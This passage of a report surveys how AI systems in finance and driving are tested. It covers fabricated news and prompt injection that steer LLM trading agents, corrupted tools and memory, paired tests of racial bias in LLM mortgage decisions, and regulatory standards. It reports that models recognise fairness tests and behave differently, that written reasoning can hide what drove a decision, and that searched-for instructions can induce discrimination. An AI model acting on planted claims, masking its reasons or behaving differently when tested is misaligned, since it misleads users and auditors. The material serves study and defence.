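Xie and colleagues tested models that predict share prices from tweets and past prices. Their data contained 10,824 cases covering 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. Because an ordinary user can't alter someone else's tweet, they added a *quote tweet*, a copy of a real tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In one example, changing "filled in" to "exercised in" changed the prediction from a rise to a fall.

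The table shows how often the added tweet reversed a correct prediction. The researchers used two search methods to choose the tweet and the word, and the last column gives the better result for each model.

| Model | Random change | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.5% or less |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

For FinGRU, the better method reached 16.4%. Both methods use the model's gradients, so they require white-box access.

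In a trading simulation with Stocknet, a $10,000 portfolio fell to about $7,500 after two years without an attack and to about $4,300 with one. The models in this study and the order-book models were research models, so both studies belong in the fourth grade of evidence. Both also predate the language models that some traders now use to read news.

### False news and language-model agents

A *trading agent* here means a program in which a language model reads prices and news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena report that the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts in 2026. They built a simple agent around OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and tested it on 15 US stocks by adding one fabricated item to the day's news. The attack required only the ability to post in public.

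False information changed the agent's order in 61.7% of 3,750 runs. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions, like the prompt injection that misled DriveLM, changed the order in only 13.8% of 3,000 runs. The order never changed in 150 repeat runs without added text, so random variation does not explain the difference.

As with the altered loan application, a changed order is not necessarily a mistake, since selling could be sensible if a chief executive really had been arrested. The success rate measures how often the agent acts on an unverified claim.

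Two false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, changed the trading decision on all 15 stocks every time. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report stopped it from changing the decision in any run. That comparison used one stock and five runs per wording, so it is much weaker evidence than the 15-stock result.

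Wang and Saxena also compared three OpenAI models on five attacks and five stocks, with three runs each:

| Type of attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several false sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Overall | 65.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% |

The overall figure counts false facts twice, because two of the five attacks were of that type. If each type counted equally, GPT-4o's average would be about 32% and GPT-5's about 46%. The researchers could not reduce GPT-5's randomness as they did for the other models, and they checked for random variation only in GPT-4o-mini. Some of GPT-5's changed orders may therefore have been due to chance, not the false news.

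The results also depended on how the false item was presented. In the main tests, it was labeled as adversarial, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When the researchers presented the same content as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, the model changed its decision in 46% of runs. Labeling false inputs in a test can therefore hide a cautious model's vulnerability to them.

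Splitting the work between several agents helped in some arrangements. On eight stocks, false information changed a single agent's decision in 75% of runs. The rate fell to 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then advised the trader, but stayed at 74% when the analysts debated with one another. The false story still appeared in the analysts' or other intermediate reports in every run, so the rate fell because the trader didn't act on it. A trader that ignores a false report of an arrest might also ignore a true one, but this test can't show whether it would, because the ordinary news led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks.

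A high attack success rate did not always mean a financial loss, because the attacker influenced which way the agent bet, but profit depended on how prices then moved. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, although one stock, Micron, accounted for more than 60% of the total gain. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

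### Corrupted tools and altered records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested faults inside trading agents as well as false news. The study used two types of agent, one that chooses its own tools at each step and one that follows a fixed sequence. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index over one month of historical prices, with no fees.

| Change | Return of the flexible agent: before, after | Return of the fixed-sequence agent: before, after |
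|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59%, 5.26% | Not given, 5.83% |
| Reversed instructions | 7.81%, 0.89% | 0.91%, 0.57% |
| False trades added to its memory | 7.81%, 1.88% | 0.99%, −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81%, 9.83% | 0.91%, −61.02% |

The first row compares false news with genuine news, which had raised the flexible agent's return from 7.81% to 11.59%. Yan and colleagues describe the fixed-sequence agent's 5.83% return as close to normal, but its return without false news was below 1% in the other tests. There was no matching run on genuine news, so the 5.83% return does not show that the agent resisted the attack.

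The last row shows fault injection in its simplest form, because the researchers falsified only what the agent read about its account and left the account itself unchanged. The flexible agent always saw zero shares of one stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose because the stock's price rose, but it had put far more of its money into a single company. The fixed-sequence agent always read that it still owned shares, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed *short selling*, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and the agent built up a very large bet against a rising market.

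A limit enforced outside the language model could have stopped both agents, but only if it used the real account record, because every order would have passed a check against the same false report.

In another test, a corrupted data tool showed the flexible agent that Microsoft and Apple shares had each lost about 60% of their value in a day. The agent spent 78% of its cash on these shares. The next day, the tool reported a recovery and the agent sold everything. On the third day, the agent wrongly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings, although it had received no false report about its holdings. A simple safeguard would have been a rule that pauses trading until a second source confirms such a large price change.

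The paper gives one return for each condition and no range across repeated runs. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The 61% loss is too large to dismiss as chance, and its cause is clear from the agent's trades.

### Why replaying prices is not a closed-loop test

The test that Yan and colleagues call closed-loop is only partly so. The agent's purchases change its cash and holdings, which affect its next decision, but prices follow the historical record whatever the agent does.

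Suppose the record shows 1,000 shares for sale at $10.00 and another 1,000 at $10.05, and the agent buys the first 1,000. In a real market, the cheapest remaining shares would then cost $10.05, and other sellers might raise their prices. In a simple replay, the next entry may still show 1,000 shares at $10.00, because nobody bought them when the data was recorded. Recorded drives have the same weakness, since the car behind does not brake.

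For one small account, this makes little difference to the price. It matters if many agents read the same headline and place the same order. A common approximation is

$$\Delta p = \lambda Q$$

where $\Delta p$ is the change in price, $Q$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, and $\lambda$ is the price change per share. Take an invented $100 stock with $\lambda$ = $0.00001. An agent that sells $16,000 worth, or 160 shares, lowers the price by less than a fifth of a cent. A thousand agents doing the same lower it by $1.60, and other programs may then sell because the price is falling.

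Whether real agents would act together is uncertain. Wang and Saxena argue that they would, because many rely on the same few models and news feeds. But in their earlier study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, responded differently from one another to price changes alone, which gives some reason for doubt. The study used 108 market situations, made by combining nine price changes, two positions and three stocks, and presenting each combination with and without an unsourced report of an SEC investigation.

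Interactive simulators let the rest of the market react to the trading agent being tested. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares replay with a simulated market full of background traders, each of which considers the current price before placing its next order. If the tested agent sells heavily, the price falls and the others respond. However, the simulated traders may not behave like real ones. A tester could check whether large orders move the simulated price as they do in real data, but a match on ordinary days would not guarantee realistic behaviour in a panic.

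*ABIDES* (2019) describes a simulator that matches buy and sell orders as they arrive, with nanosecond timing. It also includes network delays and each agent's computation time. These delays matter for false news because a fast program may sell before a slower one has finished processing the headline.

A simulator also records which agent placed each order, which the public accounts of the 2013 and 2025 events do not show. A researcher could release the same false headline in two runs, one with language-model agents and one with simple rule-based traders in their place, and compare how far prices fall. Wang and Saxena leave to future work how many agents it would take to cause a crash.

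## Does a lending decision change when only the applicant's name or group changes?

Language models available in 2024 often gave less favourable mortgage recommendations when researchers changed only the applicant's stated race. Tests of newer models have mostly found small differences or none, and some found a preference for minority applicants. None of these research experiments tested a lender's own system. An audit of a lender found a problem that changing a name would not have revealed.

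### Changed decisions in 1,000 pairs

The attacks on the German loan model did not change the applicant's age or sex. In a *paired test*, the tester changes only one of those fields or the applicant's name, then compares the approval, interest rate or advice that the two versions of the application receive. This is a metamorphic test in which the result should stay the same.

The *decision-change rate* is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

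| | Approved with name B | Rejected with name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with name A** | 560 | 28 |
| **Rejected with name A** | 12 | 400 |

The decision changed in 28 + 12 = 40 pairs, a rate of 4%. The model approved 588 applications with name A and 572 with name B, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. If the 40 changes had split 20 to 20, the rate would still be 4% but the gap would be zero, so a tester should report both the rate and the gap.

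*McNemar's test* checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. It uses only the changed pairs, with $b$ and $c$ for the two directions:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(28-12)^2}{40} = 6.4$$

If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

The tester should also run some pairs of identical applications to see how often a language model's decision changes by chance. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing demographic details altered an average of 2.2% of decisions across 11 models, which is within the study's 5% allowance for random variation.

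### The 2024 mortgage experiments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 by varying the credit score (640, 715 or 790) and labelling the applicant as Black or white. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

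A revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), also tested names or cities in place of the stated race. The table shows how Black applicants, or applicants with the corresponding name or city, fared compared with otherwise identical white ones.

| Signal of race | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
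| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | No significant difference | 0.14 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's highest share of Black residents, against the lowest | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

The gaps were larger for riskier loans. A Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

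Bowen and colleagues equate the approval gap to a drop of 120 points in a white applicant's credit score. That figure is high partly because the score had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's approvals. An extra 61 points raised the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points. The gap in interest rates was equivalent to a drop of about 30 points.

All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model approved every application, so a test of its approvals alone would have found no racial difference. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of applications labelled Black, but for nearly all of those labelled white. A tester who discarded the refusals would have missed that difference.

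The "use no bias" instruction worked well, but the researchers tested it only with stated race, which a lender would rarely give a model. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, are more sceptical of such instructions, which they suspect may hide a bias without removing it. They tested five open models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applications. Changing the stated race changed the recommended interest rate in 17% to 42% of cases, depending on the model. They set the models to always produce the same output for the same input, so these changes were not random.

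When the applicant's university, either the historically Black Howard University or Brigham Young University, replaced stated race, the range was 7% to 51%. The model Command R changed more rates with the university than with stated race, but the average gap was half as large. It may have been responding to another difference between the universities, such as Brigham Young's religious affiliation.

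### Results from newer models

A large recent test that included lending found no reliable difference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For lending, they combined 12 credit files with 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, one or two would probably have appeared significant by chance.

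This does not establish that models have improved since 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was already only 1.3 points when names signaled the applicant's group, and 12 credit files cover few kinds of borrower. In the lending rankings, the test could not rule out a penalty as large as that reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. When asked what a request was for, they identified side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as fairness tests 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models identified as tests only 2% of the time.

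Other recent tests have found preferences in the opposite direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest attributes that might affect a decision and write pairs of applications to test them. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its written reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt ratio as a decisive problem for one version and as acceptable for the other, so a reviewer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

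Names can also affect steps before the final decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing agents, asked models which of an applicant's deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, they selected deposits with non-English personal names at a rate 58.3 percentage points higher than deposits with English names. The question encourages guessing, but a lender that acted on the answers might ask some customers for more documents than others.

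Some people may never apply for a loan because they are not shown the advertisement. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), GPT-4o rated a personal loan advertisement as a good match when the search query mentioned men, but only as a fair match when it mentioned women, in all ten runs of each query. This example was chosen for its large difference, so it does not show how common such cases are.

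### Injecting a difference inside the model

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) combined a paired test with a form of fault injection. The two Bank of England researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white Americans. The decision changed in 22 pairs (1.5%), favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The resulting approval gap of 0.13 percentage points is easily explained by chance.

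They then measured the average difference the names made to the model's internal values, and added a multiple of it while the model processed 32 approved applications with white names. When they added 40 times the average difference, the model rejected nearly all of the applications. So the model retains information about the names that can affect its decision. But the added change was far larger than the average effect of a name, so the experiment does not show that the model would treat applicants unequally in ordinary use.

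Changes to the model's instructions are a more practical concern. The researchers used another language model to search for instructions that would disadvantage applicants with Black names. On 500 new pairs, the most effective instructions produced approval rates of 37.6% for white names and 10.0% for Black names. They included a direction to consider names and regional markers but did not mention race. The least effective of the four sets reported produced a gap of 1.8 percentage points. A lender that changes its instructions should therefore repeat the paired test, even if the model stays the same.

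### Themis, Aequitas and later tools

For models that use ordinary data fields, automated tools can search for pairs of applicants who differ only in a protected field, such as sex. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, which generates random applicants, changes the protected field, and measures how often the decision changes. Random applicants can include improbable combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, so the resulting rate does not describe a lender's actual customers.

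Aequitas also starts with a random search, but then makes small changes to each applicant for whom the decision changed (*Fairway*, 2020). This finds more cases because similar applicants often expose the same weakness, though many of the cases are nearly identical.

A later method uses *symbolic execution*, which works out the conditions that lead to each decision and then looks for inputs that meet different conditions. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), this method generated 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis across 12 benchmarks.

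Gradient-guided tools calculate which fields would move a pair towards the decision threshold fastest. Suppose a model approves scores of 600 or more, and it scores an applicant 650 as a man and 642 as a woman. Both versions are approved. If each $1,000 of annual income is worth two points, lowering the income by $23,000 in both versions gives scores of 604 and 596, and now only the man is approved. The eight-point difference existed before the income changed, but it affects the decision only near the threshold. A tester who compares scores as well as decisions can find the difference without this search.

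A developer can retrain the model on these pairs by giving both versions of each application the same correct decision and adding them to the training data. The choice of decision matters because approving both and rejecting both are equally consistent but have opposite effects on applicants. The developer must also test the retrained model on ordinary applications, as after retraining against attacks.

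These searches can show that a model discriminates in particular cases, but they can't prove that it never does. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) therefore proposes verification, which aims to prove fairness for whole classes of people instead of testing them one at a time.

### When other fields reveal the group

Changing one field but not related ones can create an unrealistic applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues' tool, for example, gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia. Names are also imprecise signals. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that they can suggest social class as well as ancestry. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals for the same group produced only partly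 overlapping changes. A test that uses one set of names may therefore miss a bias that another signal would reveal.

More seriously, a paired test can miss discrimination through substitutes such as postcode. Suppose a model never receives the applicant's group but deducts 30 points for living in a certain postcode, where 60% of group A and 20% of group B live. Changing the group has no effect on any decision, but the deduction lowers group A's average score by 18 points and group B's by 6.

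Researchers who use causal methods reply that these are answers to two separate questions. The *direct effect* is what changes when only the group changes, and it is zero here. The *total effect* also includes differences that arise through other fields, such as the 12 points here. To measure it, a tester must also change the postcode, using realistic data on where people live. Someone must still decide whether the postcode is a legitimate measure of risk.

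Matched-pair methods compare real people from different groups who have similar incomes, debts and credit scores, so they don't need invented applicants. The comparison can mislead if the lender knows something about the applicants that the researcher doesn't. Matching on postcode would also hide the 12-point difference in the example.

Regression studies make similar comparisons across many applications. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that accounting for applicants' characteristics roughly halved the gaps in US mortgage denials in 2018 and 2019. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that risk factors explained most of the gaps, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. It attributes at least part of that remainder to risk factors missing from its data. These studies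 cover real lending decisions, but they can't isolate the effect of an applicant's group as cleanly as an experiment can.

### Discrimination by an actual lender

A changed answer is not automatically illegal discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of discrimination under US law. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally basing a lending decision on a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group and that the lender cannot justify by creditworthiness. A paired test can provide evidence of disparate treatment, but a court would also need to know how the lender used the model's answer. A model that passes the test can still have a disparate impact.

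Coots and colleagues audited a US online lending platform that approved and priced loans without human involvement. They compared profits across groups for 79,251 loans from 2019, reasoning that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from each group.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
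| Women | 9.1% |

The results suggest that women paid too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. The platform only estimated each borrower's race and gender, using names and addresses. It also withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a separate model on the same data to look for the cause of the mispricing. That model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

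The platform's model did not use race or gender, so changing either would not have changed its decisions. Coots and colleagues found that adding both to the model would correct the errors, but this would violate fair-lending law. The corrected model would also give different risk estimates to otherwise identical men and women, so it could fail the paired test that the original passed.

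## What testing do regulators and standards require?

Most rules require a company to test its system but let the company choose what to change and how much error to accept. Two laws are more specific. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives a formula for when a car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it, and an EU regulation on algorithmic trading sets the volume of messages a firm must test with. The main vehicle safety standards are voluntary, and in April 2026 US bank supervisors dropped their advice on sensitivity analysis.

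### ISO 26262 and fault injection

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Carmakers often require their suppliers to follow it, though it is not a law. Engineers first give each hazard a level from A to D, where D is the most demanding. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could control it.

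The standard then recommends test methods for each level. For a single unit of software, it recommends fault injection at levels A to C and highly recommends it at D. For tests of several units together, or of the hardware's safety mechanisms, it highly recommends fault injection at C and D. A company that skips a highly recommended method has to justify its alternative.

Fault injection here mainly tests whether a safety mechanism catches the fault. One of the standard's hardware measures, the *single-point fault metric*, depends on the answer:

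$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{uncaught}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{total}}$ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, and $\lambda_{\text{uncaught}}$ is the rate of faults that can cause danger on their own and that no mechanism catches. Suppose a computer has 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 400 could be dangerous on their own. If the mechanisms catch 97.5% of the 400, 10 remain and the metric is 99%, which is the target for level D. If fault injection shows that they catch only 90%, 40 remain and the metric falls to 96%, which is below the 97% target for level C.

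Jha and colleagues assumed that backup systems would take over when bit flips crashed NVIDIA's software. A company following ISO 26262 would have to support that assumption with evidence.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 (2022), another voluntary standard, covers such cases. In its terms, the glare is a *triggering condition* and the weakness it exposes is a *functional insufficiency*. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually drives safely without help.

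Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones with methods such as scenario searches and road tests. They set their own limit for the remaining risk. If a company accepts one hazardous event per million hours, and such events occur independently, it needs about three million hours without one to be 95% confident that it has met the limit. At a rate of exactly one per million hours, the probability of seeing no events in that time is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

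ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. Under it, developers should specify, check and maintain training data as carefully as code, explain with evidence why the AI's remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the system after release. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO must later convert to a full standard or withdraw. It sets no universal pass mark, such as a density of fog in which a network must still detect the road.

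### What the UN rules add

UN Regulation 157 is binding in countries that apply it, where a carmaker needs approval before it can sell an automated lane-keeping system. Its rule for cut-ins uses time to collision. The car must avoid a collision if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows the system 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

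With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The most dangerous cut-in from the evolutionary search described earlier had the same speed difference and a gap of 12 metres, so the car would have to avoid a crash. The rule would not require this at a gap of 11 metres. This lets testers separate failures from crashes they consider unavoidable.

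Fault injection is also part of the approval. The authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit by applying false output signals, and check how the system reacts. It does not test simultaneous faults. Testing one unit covers only a small share of the possible faults, so approval also relies on an audit of the manufacturer's own analysis and tests. The auditors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so these voluntary standards have a role in legal approval.

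The regulation also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for example by slowing down. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD lacks a similar capability. Regulation 157 does not apply to FSD, however, because it covers automated driving rather than driver assistance, and because the United States does not use UN approvals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA had to request Tesla's detection distances after the crashes.

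The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems. It combines track and road tests, reports from vehicles in use, and an audit of the manufacturer's safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The regulation would cover far more situations than lane keeping, but a safety case is harder to compare between manufacturers than a formula.

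### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to have suitable protection against adversarial examples. They must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider states in the instructions for use. Another article requires tests against measures and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, and the Act gives no figures for any of these requirements.

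The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. A model like the one at BGL BNP Paribas would probably be high-risk when it assesses private customers, while a fraud model like Sony's would not. The provider of a credit model can carry out the required assessment itself, without an outside body. Providers must examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not prescribe a paired test.

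These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone uses, partly because the technical standards that would add detail to the general wording were not ready. Lenders have more time, but they have to design their tests without knowing exactly what a supervisor will accept.

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in a car that needs approval under EU vehicle law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. If the Commission adds these requirements, carmakers will meet them through vehicle approval.

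### US guidance on bank models

For 15 years, US supervisors advised banks to perturb their models' inputs. The FDIC's version of this older guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), recommends *sensitivity analysis*, which means making small changes to inputs and checking that the outputs stay within an expected range chosen by the bank. It also recommends that banks stress-test models with extreme values, decide what to do with the results, and review each model at least once a year.

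The older guidance also says that changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 18%. Cutting the applicant's income by 5% raises the estimate to 18.5%, and raising repayments by 5% raises it to 18.6%. If the effects added up, both changes together would give 19.1%. If the model gives 24% instead, the bank has found an interaction that neither test alone would have shown. With a risk limit of 20%, that interaction would change the bank's decision.

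On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions neither sensitivity analysis nor stress tests of models. It lists other possible tests, such as running the model on data from outside its training sample or from a different period. These tests are useful, but an ordinary sample may contain none of the altered records that CoEvA2 found. The new guidance also drops the annual review and lets banks set the frequency to suit the model. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

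Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The older text was also guidance, but Orrick notes that banks relied heavily on it. Removing a recommendation can therefore change what banks do, even if their legal duties stay the same.

The new guidance is also narrower in scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the FDIC's version of the earlier guidance generally excluded only those below $1 billion. The new guidance covers conventional AI, such as the random forest in Luxembourg, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that let a language model recommend mortgage decisions would have to rely on its general risk controls. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) reports that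 the agencies plan to ask for information on such systems.

The new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, so the faulty import routine in the invented lending example at the start of this report would not count as a model. The bank should still check the quality of the data its credit model receives.

### Testing trading algorithms

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. They must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and continues to work under market stress. The tests must take place away from the live market. The firm then introduces the algorithm with limits, for example on the number of shares it trades or the size of its orders.

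Each year, the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the previous six months. These tests show whether the software can cope with the load, but not whether it responds sensibly to what the messages contain, such as a false headline or a false record of the firm's holdings, which can arrive in a single message. The general duty to prevent unintended behaviour could cover these cases, but the firm chooses how to test for them.

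Other controls limit the damage when a test misses something. Firms must block orders above set prices or sizes, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. They must also record who changed an algorithm and who approved the change. The older US guidance gave banks similar advice about protecting model code. Records of changes could help a firm find unauthorised ones like those at Two Sigma.

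### The UK debate over AI stress tests

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted firms to prepare for market shocks that automated systems trigger. The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

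The Bank rejected that description but partly accepted the recommendation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI (Breeden, 2026). She said the Bank was studying a range of economic outcomes from AI, adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of AI trading agents to find out when they might all buy or sell together. The simulations are the part of her reply closest to the committee's concern, and they address a question that Wang and Saxena left open. However, they are research, and firms are not required to test their own agents in them.

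The FCA argued that its existing rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already apply to AI. It also pointed to sandboxes and live testing (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The Supercharged Sandbox, for example, gives firms real-world data and computing power for experiments (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It can improve testing at firms that choose to use it, but firms with weak models are not required to take part.

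The Bank's position had shifted somewhat by June, when Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The article treats her remarks as the Bank's first signal that AI may need its own rules. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

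Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario with frontier AI, the most capable models available. The Bank will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore services such as payments. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

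This meets only part of the committee's request. A bank could restore its payments quickly after a cyberattack and still have a credit model that approves altered applications, or a trading agent that sells in response to a false headline. A separate exercise in December 2026 will test how the authorities coordinate during several AI-related incidents, so it won't test the models either.

### The texts compared

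| Text and status | What the tester varies | Who tests | When | Pass criterion | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, voluntary | Hardware and software faults | The developer | During development | Safety mechanisms work, with numerical targets for hardware | None required |
| ISO 21448, voluntary | Conditions such as glare, and misuse | The developer | Development and use | Remaining risk within the developer's limit | None required |
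| ISO/PAS 8800, voluntary | AI inputs and data | The developer | Development and use | The developer's safety requirements | None required |
| UN Regulation 157, law | Traffic, and a fault in at least one unit | The manufacturer and the approval authority | Before approval | Includes a formula for cut-ins | No general duty |
| EU AI Act, law from December 2027 for credit scoring | The provider decides | The provider | Before sale, then throughout use | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Accuracy in the instructions for use |
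| US model-risk guidance of 2026, not enforceable | The bank decides | The bank or an outside party | Usually before first use, then as needed | The bank's own thresholds | None required |
| EU Regulation 2017/589, law | Market conditions and message volume | The investment firm | Before deployment, then yearly | No disorderly trading, and twice the peak load | None required |
| Bank of England test of 2027, supervisory exercise | A scenario with frontier AI | Firms and the Bank | 2027 | How well firms respond and restore services | General findings after past cyber tests, without firms' individual results |

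### Should regulators prescribe the tests?

The best argument for prescribed tests is that a company choosing its own method can make its system look better than it is, even by accident. In Sony's loan experiment, a wrong threshold in the testing tool hid every successful attack, and DeepTest's failure count depended heavily on how much error the researchers accepted. If each company sets its own threshold and reports only that it passed, a supervisor can't tell whether one system is safer than another.

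However, *AI in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm HFW, argues that the UK's existing principles can already deal with the risks. Insurance Journal reports that the FCA opposes AI-specific rules because the technology changes so quickly. The traffic sign studies support the FCA's concern about the pace of change, because a test based on the older attack methods might have passed cars that were vulnerable to DiffSign.

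Companies may also train a model for the prescribed test. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training on one attack can help a model against that attack but weaken it against another. Such a model would do very well on a test that used only the first attack.

Regulation 157 offers a partial solution. It fixes the required result but lets testers choose the exact speeds and distances, so a manufacturer can't prepare for just one cut-in. Financial supervisors could similarly require every lender to test with its real decision threshold, use only valid records, and report performance on ordinary applications too. They could change the attack from year to year. This would cost more than a fixed test and require staff who understand the attacks, which is a good reason to start with large lenders.

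Publishing the results is a separate decision. Sony's concern about revealing weaknesses also applies to a list of the fields that cause errors in a bank's model. Publishing only the failure rate, the number of tests and the rules for a valid case would reveal much less.
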